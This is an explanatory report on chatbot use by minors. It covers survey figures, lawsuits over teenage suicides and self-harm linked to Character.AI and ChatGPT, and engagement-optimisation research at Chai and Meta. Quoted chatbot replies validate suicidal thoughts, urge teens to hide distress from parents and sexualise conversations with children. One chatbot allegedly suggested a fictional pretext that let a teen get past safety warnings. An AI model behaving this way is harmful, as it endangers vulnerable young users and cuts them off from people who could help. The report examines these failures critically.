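# Chatbot harms to minors and the duty of care owed by companies whose chatbots are built to prolong conversation

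## What are companion chatbots, and how do teenagers use them?

A companion chatbot is a program that sustains a human-like relationship with a user across many conversations, acting as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character. Character.AI and Replika are the best-known examples. A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, handles whatever task a user brings to it, though many users also confide in it. Large numbers of minors (people under 18) have used both kinds since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Public concern grew after several teenagers died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots and their parents sued the companies. The families argue that a company whose product keeps a young person talking owes that person a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to them. How widely such a duty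 would apply depends partly on what these products do and how many teenagers rely on them.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Each of these products runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers train the model by having it predict the next word in a very large body of writing. They then adjust it so that it tends to produce the kind of reply that human raters prefer. To answer a message, the software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete.

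The model keeps nothing from one message to the next. It can follow a conversation only because the app sends it the earlier exchange with each new message. The app also adds text that the user normally doesn't see. This text includes a persona instruction, which describes the character the replies should fit, and may include persistent memory, which consists of notes the software saved from earlier conversations.

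Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl types that nobody sat with her at lunch. The model might receive an instruction to write as Leo, a sarcastic but loyal boy in her year, then a saved note that she fell out with her friend Jess in September, then the last two hundred messages, and finally the line about lunch. Given this text, a wry reply asking whether Jess was there is a likely continuation. Nobody at the company wrote that reply, and Leo is fictional, so the mention of Jess comes from the saved note rather than from anyone remembering her.

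The earlier conversation is part of the input, so it also affects later replies, and a chat that has been a romance for weeks tends to remain one. A few sentences of instruction can give a general-purpose model the persona of a boyfriend, which is one reason the product categories are less distinct than they look.

### Companion apps, built-in chatbots and ChatGPT

Companion apps sell the relationship itself. Replika gives each user a single companion to name and shape, while Character.AI hosts a huge stock of characters, most of them written by other users. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey report for the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, noted that some companion apps claim to be for adults but rely on users to state their own age, and that Character.AI marketed itself to children as young as 13. (Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s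 in November 2025, after the surveys of that year.)

Social media companies put chatbots in apps teenagers already use. Snapchat's My AI appears in the same app as messages from friends, and Meta AI works inside Instagram and WhatsApp. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic market ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as assistants, and most young users treat them that way.

Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22 about chatbots. The products that came up were general-purpose ones, above all ChatGPT. Some interviewees flatly opposed using them for emotional support, while others did so regularly. In *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, the chief medical officer of the Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity, similarly observed that many young people take mental health concerns to general-purpose tools that weren't designed for them.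 A product's label is therefore a poor guide to the relationship a young person has with it. A homework assistant with memory switched on can become a confidant without anyone intending it, and legislators who want to regulate "companion chatbots" have had to define the term with some care.

### How many teenagers use chatbots

For *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots. About three in ten teenagers used them every day, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. Fewer teenagers used Character.AI, which was twice as common in households earning under $75,000 (14%) as in higher-income households (7%).

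Newer surveys include younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds (67%) had used a chatbot, ranging from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 77% of those aged 16 and 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, summarised a second Common Sense Media survey, which found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds, and more than a third of nine-year-olds, had done so. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The two surveys differ by around ten points for 9- to 12-year-olds, even though the same organisation produced both in the same year, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

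That warning applies most to a widely reported figure from Robb and Mann's survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, in which 72% said they had used an "AI companion" at least once. This is hard to reconcile with the Pew result, because a smaller share of teenagers reported using any chatbot at all that autumn. Robb and Mann asked whether teenagers had ever used a companion, while Pew asked whether they used chatbots, which may explain some of the gap. The definition of a companion probably explains more. Teenagers read that companions were "like digital friends or characters", with Character.AI and Replika as examples, but also that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion counted. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with the language models behind them, though he thought the true number was still large. In the same survey,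 only 33% of teenagers said they used AI companions for any kind of social interaction or relationship, and 46% regarded them mainly as tools.

### How many use them for emotional support

Published figures here range from 12% to nearly two-thirds. The low figure comes from the same Pew survey and appears in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The high figure comes from the Jed Foundation's survey of students, reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The figures from RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) and from an international Gallup poll, covered in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), fall in between.

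| Source | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 Americans aged 13–17, spring 2025 | Using an AI companion for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| RAND | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Seeking advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
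| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |
| Gault, on Gallup | More than 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| NPR, on the Jed Foundation | 5,500 American students aged 9–17 | Using it for schoolwork and also as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

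Much of the spread seems to come from how the survey questions are worded. NPR spoke to Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grade average would survive. That clearly fits RAND's description, but he might not tick a box marked "emotional support." The headline figures in Robb and Mann's survey and the Pew survey are far apart, but both surveys have a result of 12% on a narrow question.

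RAND's sample runs up to age 21, and use was more common among those over 18, so the share among minors must be somewhat below 19.2%. Only RAND has an earlier figure for comparison, from a similar survey the year before that found 13.1%. The practice is therefore growing fast, though its exact size is uncertain. On a cautious reading, about one American teenager in eight was getting what they would call emotional support from a chatbot in late 2025, and by the spring of 2026 about a third of children aged 9 to 17 had at some point talked to AI about their feelings. Far fewer did so often. In the Common Sense Media survey, 13% of young AI users discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at least weekly, and 5% did so daily.

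These figures may all be underestimates. Pew and the polling firm behind the March 2026 survey both recruited teenagers through their parents (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). A teenager who has kept a chatbot secret from the family might well not mention it in a survey that came through a parent. American figures may also be low by world standards. In the Gallup poll, 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI for any purpose at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

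### Do they prefer chatbots to people?

When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about their feelings or a personal problem, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. The share choosing a chatbot was higher among children who often felt lonely (14%) and those who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten (16%).

Robb and Mann reported that 33% of companion users had at least once chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation. Half of that group had done so only once or twice. Among all teenagers, including nonusers, about a quarter had ever done so and about 3% did so frequently. Eighty percent of companion users spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% spent less. Robb and Mann also reported that 31% of teenagers find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends, but this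 figure deserves less weight because it is a share of all teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion.

A smaller group of teenagers does seem to turn to chatbots more than to people for support. Hopelab cites a national survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. Among teenagers who used chatbots for emotional support, nearly half turned to them more often than to the people in their lives. If those two sets of users are roughly the same, this smaller group is somewhat under a tenth of all American teenagers.

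### What teenagers say they get from it

Entertainment is the reason teenagers most often give for using companion chatbots. Robb and Mann let users pick up to three reasons, and 30% chose entertainment and 28% curiosity, ahead of advice (18%), constant availability (17%) and freedom from judgement (14%). Twelve percent said they could tell a companion things they would not tell friends or family.

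Some teenagers use companions to practise social skills. In the same survey, 39% of companion users, and 45% of the girls, said they had applied a social skill they practised with the AI in real life, most often how to start a conversation. The other 60% did not use companions for practice. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 47% of young AI users who found it hard to make friends had practised conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 37% of those who found it easy. A shy fourteen-year-old may plausibly gain something from practising with a partner that cannot laugh at them. However, these are the teenagers' own accounts, and neither survey tested whether anyone's skills improved.

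Hopelab interviewed too few people to show how common each use is, but its interviews better explain why young people turn to chatbots. One teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she didn't feel judged. A young woman used one because she did not want to "trauma dump all over your friends". Another asked a chatbot at about four in the morning how to manage stress, and it suggested a common calming exercise. Several wanted more detailed advice than their parents gave. When a boy was nervous before a big soccer game, his father told him only to focus, and the chatbot gave him steps for doing so.

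The interviewees repeatedly mentioned privacy, but they were partly mistaken about it. One said that you can simply delete a ChatGPT log. Classmates won't hear what a teenager tells a chatbot, which is probably the kind of privacy that matters most at fifteen, but the company has access to the conversation. Robb and Mann quote Character.AI's terms of June 2025, which gave the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence over what users wrote. Privacy from family and friends also hides trouble from anyone who could help. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody.

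Nearly all of them (92%) called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers warn that these ratings may reflect the quality of the advice less than the chatbots' sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or of the users' interests. Some teenagers have noticed this tendency. A girl in the Hopelab interviews asked why anyone with a source of constant agreement would "go talk to somebody who might disagree with you". An older interviewee had grown irritated with friends who answered more slowly than the chatbot.

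### Why adolescence matters

Developmental psychologists give two main reasons to think teenagers differ from adults here. The brain's response to reward strengthens around puberty, and acceptance by other people is among the rewards that matter most. The systems that restrain impulses mature more slowly, into the twenties. In a 2005 experiment, Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had people of different ages play a driving game, either alone or with friends watching. Teenagers took many more risks when friends were watching, while adults drove much the same either way. Later research has added that teenagers vary a great deal and often show good judgement when they are calm and have time to think, conditions that are missing when a distressed teenager is typing to a chatbot at two in the morning.

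Applying the driving-game result about friends to chatbots is an inference. It is reasonable if warm, instant replies affect teenagers as social approval does, but the experiment does not show that they do. Hopelab is concerned about a slower effect, because young people form their identities and social abilities largely through relationships with other people, including the awkward parts, such as apologising or waiting for an answer. Younger teenagers may also be less guarded. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted a companion's advice quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17.

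## What happened to the teenagers in the documented cases?

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from lawsuits. Each begins with a complaint, in which the family's lawyers set out what they intend to prove. Much of the complaint is allegation, but parts of it quote messages from the young person's phone or account. These messages are better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, although the lawyers chose which ones to quote. The companies have replied in statements and court filings, usually at less length.

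### Juliana Peralta

Juliana was a 13-year-old honour-roll student in Thornton, Colorado, who loved art. She downloaded Character.AI in August 2023. Apple's App Store rated the app 12+ at the time, so she did not need a parent's approval. She began confiding in Hero, a chatbot based on a video game character. She took her own life that November, after talking to it for less than three months.

Journalists from two news organisations have read about 300 pages of one girl's conversations with a chatbot called Hero, which makes hers one of the better documented cases. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) reports that the early chats were about friends and difficult classes, but that she later told Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal. The replies quoted in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) are warm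 and loyal. When she felt left out by her friends, Hero promised never to leave her out. When she wrote that there was no hope and she was going to write a suicide letter, Hero asked her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I."

In some replies, Hero did suggest that Juliana tell people in her life how she felt, and it advised her to keep an appointment her mother had made with a therapist. She died about a week before that appointment. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, said that Juliana "didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization". Her parents' lawyers allege that the app "severed the healthy attachment pathways" between Juliana and her family, but the published messages do not show that much. The evidence is stronger for their claims about what the product lacked. Character.AI confirmed to the Post that it first added a pop-up directing users to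 a crisis line around October 2024, roughly two years after launch and almost a year after Juliana's death.

The family charged devices in the hallway at night, and Montoya occasionally checked which apps Juliana had. Her parents knew she had mild anxiety and had become distant, but Montoya assumed she was texting friends. After Juliana's death, police found Character.AI on her phone, open to a conversation that CBS News called "romantic". The family did not learn until 2025 that she had told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts. Montoya also found sexually explicit conversations with 10 to 20 other characters, and says that Juliana initiated none of them. Character.AI would not comment on the litigation, but said that it took users' safety very seriously and had always prioritised it.

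### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI in April 2023 and grew attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives his mother Megan Garcia's account of the months before his death. He quit the junior varsity basketball team, his grades fell, and he shut himself in his room. His family found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia says she discovered his relationship with the chatbot only after he died.

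Garcia alleges that the conversations were sexually explicit, and that Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. Five days before he died, his parents took away his phone because he had been in trouble at school, not knowing how much losing it would affect him. Garcia later learned that he had tried to reach Character.AI through her Kindle and her work computer.

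The most disputed exchange began when the character asked Sewell whether he had been considering suicide. He answered that he was worried about dying in pain. The character replied "Don't talk that way" but then said this was not a good reason "not to go through with it". Garcia's lawyers also quote the reply without its opening words, which makes it look more like encouragement. The full version could be a garbled attempt to talk him out of it. Even if so, the character stayed in its role after a child disclosed suicidal thoughts, and Garcia alleges that the company neither offered him help nor told his parents. On the night he died, he found his phone and told the character that he was coming home. According to Garcia, who cites the police report, the character encouraged him to.

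Character.AI denied Garcia's allegations in court, PolitiFact reports. The company has since introduced a separate model for users under 18 and a notice for teenagers who spend more than an hour on the platform. Garcia also sued Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders in 2024. Google says it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

### The Texas children and other survivors

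Two Texas mothers sued Character.AI in December 2024 on behalf of children who are alive. A.F. and A.R.'s *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) gives their account and identifies everyone in both families by initials.

J.F., an autistic boy, was 15 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. His parents banned social media at home, limited his screen time and had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but the app's rating was low enough to avoid the block. Over the following months, his mother says, he almost stopped talking, hid in his room, ate less and lost twenty pounds. He had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. When his parents took his phone, he punched, kicked and bit his mother. A psychologist and several therapists could not work out what was wrong. In November 2023 his mother opened the app for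 the first time, after finding a message in which he urged a sibling to download it.

J.F.'s mother also found photographs of self-inflicted injuries. J.F. told her the app had taught him to hurt himself, and she says he had never done so before. One character described its own self-harm to him as a source of relief, and another blamed his parents for his injuries. When he wrote that he planned to show his parents the injuries so they could help, a character replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care", and J.F. agreed. His mother alleges that other characters made sexual advances to him and presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time.

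A.F. and A.R. acknowledge that the replies varied. One character asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and told him to "call a hotline or something". They argue that this was chance, because whether he got concern or mockery depended on which character he was talking to.

B.R. was nine when an older child at a youth group showed her Character.AI. She used it for almost two years before her mother, who ran the youth group, found out in October 2024. The mother alleges that sexualised conversations led B.R. to develop sexualised behaviour early, but her account includes no quoted messages, so it is harder to assess than the account of J.F.'s case.

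More suits followed in September 2025. A New York family says that its 14-year-old daughter, "Nina" in the court papers, attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to Character.AI, and spent five days in intensive care. The family alleges that characters had suggested her mother was "clearly mistreating and hurting" her. The case of another 13-year-old, from Weld County, Colorado, concerns sexually explicit conversation and isolation from friends and family, according to The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025).

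The evidence on disordered eating is more limited. A.F. and A.R. allege that Character.AI characters coached teenage girls in anorexic behaviour, but their children are not among those girls. J.F. lost weight and became generally withdrawn, but his mother does not describe the weight loss as an eating disorder.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT rather than a companion app. He began using it regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry and chemistry. Late that autumn he wrote to it about loneliness and anxiety, and about feeling nothing after his dog and grandmother died. In December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes the reply, which presented this as a common way for anxious people to regain a sense of control.

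Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods from January 2025, and that he told it about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. Several of the quoted replies concern his family. When Adam wrote that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and she had said nothing, ChatGPT replied that he was not invisible to it. After he described a difficult talk with her about his mental health, ChatGPT said it was "wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." In the last hours of conversation, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents. He died on 11 April 2025, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his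 devices.

Other replies were more protective. In March ChatGPT told him that he was describing active suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". After one attempt, it warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. The Raines concede that when he wrote that he would kill himself that night, it gently suggested that he reach out for help, but they object that the conversation then continued.

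The *First Amended Complaint* counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. It also states that OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates the probability that a message contains self-harm content, flagged 377 messages, with the weekly number rising from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. It puts Adam's average time on ChatGPT at 3.7 hours a day by March and states that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The Raines allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation and that its software gave a self-harm score of zero to his last photograph, which showed his preparations.

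The 1,275 mentions of suicide presumably include replies that tried to help by naming a suicide hotline. Only 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% and only 23 above 90%, so a flag often meant that the software rated self-harm content as possible rather than likely. The tenfold increase in flags over time, alongside several hours of use a day, is more telling, because a company could look for such a change without having to judge any single message correctly.

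In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" and had not caused his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. A message quoted by his parents supports this, as he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored his repeated attempts to reach out. That is evidence of how Adam saw things, but it does not establish what those people noticed or did.

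OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, according to NBC News's report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). Adam did get past some warnings by claiming to be writing about a fictional character, but the Raines say ChatGPT suggested that explanation to him. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

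The two accounts are compatible on the number of referrals. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, and OpenAI's figure, even if exact, does not show what the next message contained. A hundred referrals would matter much more if each had ended the discussion of suicide than if the chatbot resumed it a few lines later, as it did in the exchanges the family quotes.

### Amaurie Lacey, Mathias Habib and later suits

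Amaurie Lacey, 17, lived in Georgia. Fortune (2025) reported that his case was the only one involving a teenager among seven that two legal groups brought against OpenAI in November 2025. His family's lawyers allege that he turned to ChatGPT for help, but that it left him addicted and depressed and eventually gave him information about how to end his life. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published later that month, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the new filings.

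Mathias Habib died at 15, and his family sued OpenAI in October 2026. Tech Justice Law, one of the two legal groups that filed the case, describes him as a healthy boy at the top of his class with no history of mental health problems. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. His father, Charbel Habib, spoke of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". The lawyers also say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

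If that description is accurate, Mathias had no known earlier problems and may have used ChatGPT fairly little, whereas Adam was already in distress and used it for hours a day. A court that accepted the family's account would have to consider harm from a chatbot's arguments, as well as from long use or a poor response to a crisis. However, the lawyers' announcement quotes none of the conversations, and a teenager can hide distress from family and police.

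The death of Sam Nelson is a borderline case because he was 19, but he had relied on ChatGPT since high school, according to Ars Technica's *"Will I be OK?" Teen died after ChatGPT pushed deadly mix* (2026). His parents allege that he trusted the chatbot's advice on using drugs safely and died after following it. More suits are likely, since OpenAI has disclosed that plaintiffs' lawyers told a California court they intended to file new cases. The Kentucky Attorney General sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children more generally.

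### The cases side by side

| Young person | Chatbot and use | Harm alleged | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Character.AI, August to November 2023 | Suicide; sexualised conversation | About 300 pages of chats, read by CBS News and The Washington Post |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14 | Character.AI, April 2023 to February 2024 | Suicide; sexualised conversation; withdrawal | Quoted chats, journal entries and his mother's account |
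| J.F., 15 when he began | Character.AI, from April 2023 | Self-harm; violence at home; withdrawal; weight loss; sexualised conversation | Screenshots from A.F. and A.R. |
| B.R., 9 when she began | Character.AI, almost two years | Sexualised conversation and behaviour | Her mother's account |
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT, September 2024 to April 2025; 3.7 hours a day by March | Suicide after several attempts | Quoted chats and counts in the *First Amended Complaint*; OpenAI's answer |
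| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | ChatGPT, at first for help | Suicide; addiction; depression | His family's allegations |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT, about three months | Suicide | Statements by his father and Tech Justice Law |

In the cases with quoted messages, a young person discloses distress and the chatbot validates it. The family does not find out, and nobody refers the conversation to a person who could act. Juliana's chatbot offered her affection and encouragement, while J.F.'s agreed that his parents were to blame, which he may have found just as welcome.

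Chatbots sent Adam and J.F. messages discouraging them from telling their parents. Juliana kept her suicidal thoughts from her family even though Hero encouraged her to tell people. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who sought mental health advice from chatbots had also told nobody, so silence alone does not set these cases apart. Chatbot messages that encourage secrecy are a different problem because they discourage teenagers who are close to asking for help, as both boys were.

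The failure to hand these teenagers over to human help is the best supported part of the pattern, because the evidence for it does not depend on which messages a lawyer picked. The parents of Juliana, Sewell and Adam learned what their children had been writing only after the children died. J.F.'s parents found his chats by searching his phone, while the professionals they had consulted were trying to explain his behaviour without knowing about them. OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals in Adam's case, but each was a suggestion that left a suicidal 16-year-old to seek help himself.

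Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told The Washington Post that the right support at a critical moment can help a suicidal person survive, and that a chatbot could be part of that support. She thought the software in the publicized cases seemed to put empathy and the specialness of the relationship ahead of "the person staying alive".

### How reliable the record is

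A small group of lawyers assembled most of this record. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that also sues social media companies, has represented the families of Juliana, Sewell, J.F., B.R., Amaurie and Mathias. Tech Justice Law worked on several of the same cases and on Adam's. Lawyers look for cases that resemble ones they already have. In Juliana's case, a lawyer going through her notebooks with her mother noticed that Juliana had repeatedly written "I will shift", as Sewell had in his journal. Some of the similarity between the complaints may therefore come from how the firms choose and present their clients. The lawsuits also leave out any cases in which a chatbot helped a teenager, such as by persuading them to call a crisis line.

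The same phrase shows how hard it is to isolate the chatbot's influence. Police thought it referred to the idea of moving one's consciousness into a desired reality. Juliana discussed the idea with Hero, but people also discuss it in online forums, and either could have influenced her more.

Most of the conversations are not public. J.F.'s mother captured only a fraction of his and says the company holds the rest, so the quoted replies could be rare failures or typical ones. One test suggests that harmful replies were not rare on Character.AI. Researchers from the nonprofit Parents Together posed as children in 50 hours of conversations there and logged more than 600 instances of harm, CBS News reported. One character advised a researcher posing as a 13-year-old to stop taking antidepressants and hide this from her mother. Parents Together campaigns on the issue and decided for itself what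 counted as harm, so the rate of one instance every five minutes is only a rough guide. The test also predates Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s in late 2025.

A before-and-after account also cannot establish cause. J.F.'s mother dates his decline to the months after he downloaded the app, but he had already struggled at school, and the change came in mid-adolescence. Adam's suicidal thoughts went back years. None of this rules out that a chatbot made things worse, and someone who is already vulnerable may be easier to harm.

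Courts have tested very little of this at trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the families' suits, which leaves the disputed facts undecided. Adam's case may yield a fuller record. OpenAI complained that his parents had quoted "selective portions" of his chats and gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025 the company said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

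## How are chatbots made to keep people talking?

A company can influence how long people talk to its chatbot through how it trains the model, chooses among possible replies, and designs the surrounding app. Some companies have published papers about doing this on purpose, which is called engagement optimisation. In other cases, longer use seems to be a by-product of training a chatbot to please people. The difference matters in court, where a family may have to show what a company intended or could have foreseen. It also affects the remedy, since a company can drop a target it chose but has to notice an unintended tendency before fixing it.

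### Why more use pays

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that three of six popular apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai) carried advertisements and that all but one of the six sold paid extras. An app with advertisements generally earns more the longer people use it.

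A company that sells subscriptions needs retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days, because a subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand. Session length, the duration of one continuous conversation, matters to the company only if long sessions make people more likely to pay or renew. John Bennett's analysis of the California bill *SB 243* (2025) for state legislators puts typical fees at $10 to $20 a month, which buys more control over a companion's appearance, traits or voice. Replika reserves some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying users.

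Investors also look at usage. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that OpenAI, then valued at $500 billion, needed billions more for staff, chips and data centres. To justify that money, it had to keep increasing the number of people who used and paid for ChatGPT. Conversations also provide training data for better models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta logs millions of exchanges with its chatbot characters and uses a selection of them to train the next version.

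Computing costs give a subscription business some reason to limit very long sessions, but hardly any reason to discourage short daily visits. Every reply uses processor time, and a message late in a long chat usually costs more to answer than an early one, because the app sends the earlier conversation along with it. A subscriber who talks for five hours a day may cost more than they pay.

### Chai's experiments

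The most explicit public account of engagement optimisation, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), is now more than three years old. It describes work on Chai, a companion app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers' stated aim was to make chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". They started with GPT-J, a language model that is small by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland.

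They then needed a way to tell engaging replies from dull ones. Paying people to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so the team labeled replies by what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure. A stricter version counted the last two replies as failures. Chai had 50 million partial conversations to label this way.

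The team used these labels to train a reward model, a second and much smaller model that estimates how likely a reply is to keep the user talking. The chatbot generated four possible replies to each message, and the app displayed the one the reward model scored highest. Suppose a user writes that she had a bad day at school. Two of the possible replies sympathise, but one then wishes her good night and the other asks what happened. If users had tended to answer questions like that, the reward model would score the reply with the question higher, even though nobody had told the chatbot to ask questions.

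Chai tested the system by giving some users replies chosen by the reward model and others the chatbot's ordinary replies. Irvine and colleagues report that the chosen replies increased average conversation length by up to 70%. They also spent thirty days comparing three reward models, each trained to predict something different.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
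|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Keeping someone talking and giving them a reason to return are partly separate goals, and a company that cares about monthly revenue would choose the third version over the first. The third version still made conversations about a sixth longer.

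Training on users' behaviour also lengthened conversations more than training on their ratings. Users gave four stars out of four to 84% of the replies they rated, which left little to learn from, and reward models trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The gain from behavioural data grew as more was added, reaching about 50% with 24 million examples, and it had not levelled off.

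The team settled on four candidate replies because of cost and speed. Choosing among sixteen instead of four made conversations nearly 14% longer, but each doubling of the number of candidates doubled the computing cost. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

The paper is rough in places, with "X%" where some of the results should be. However, the effects in the live tests were large compared with the margins of error, and the retention trials had at least 10,000 new users per group. The assumption that a user who keeps typing is enjoying the conversation is weaker, because a delighted user and one too upset to stop would produce the same labels. The labels also count the replies just before any ending as failures, so a reply that persuaded a lonely teenager to put the phone down and talk to her mother would get the same label as a boring one.

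### How a small change adds up

A slight change in each reply can have a large effect on the length of a conversation. If the user continues with probability *p* after every reply, the conversation ends at exactly the *n*th reply with probability *p*^(*n*−1) × (1 − *p*), and the average length is 1/(1 − *p*) replies. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.97 therefore increases the average from 20 replies (1/0.05) to about 33 (1/0.03).

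Raising the chance that a user continues after each reply from 95% to 97% makes the average conversation two-thirds longer, because the chance of leaving falls from 5% to 3%. If conversations averaged 20 replies, the chance of continuing would need to rise only from 95% to just under 96% to match the 23.6% gain in Chai's thirty-day test. Someone comparing two such replies would probably not see which was better at holding attention.

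Users do not leave conversations at a constant rate. Irvine and colleagues compared the lengths of one day's conversations with a zeta distribution, a curve that allows for many more very long conversations than a constant rate would. An average can therefore hide what happens to the heaviest users, who are of most concern here.

### Later practice at Meta and elsewhere

Meta has since used a more elaborate version of this idea. Nie and colleagues worked on the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to improve "user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is the average share of days on which people use the characters, and depth is how much they use them when they do, although the published definition doesn't specify the unit of use.

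Trained annotators compared replies and picked the more engaging one, and Meta trained its main reward model on their choices. Other models predicted what users would do, including whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used that prediction, along with the chance of a thumbs-up, to help choose which replies to train on. Because Meta trained its chatbot on the chosen replies, the tendency to give engaging replies became part of the model, whereas Chai had filtered replies as it sent them and left the chatbot itself unchanged.

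Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on users for a week each. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The reward model rated the other version's replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time, an unusually high rate, but depth of use fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had optimized too heavily for an imperfect measure and capped that rate at 65% for later versions.

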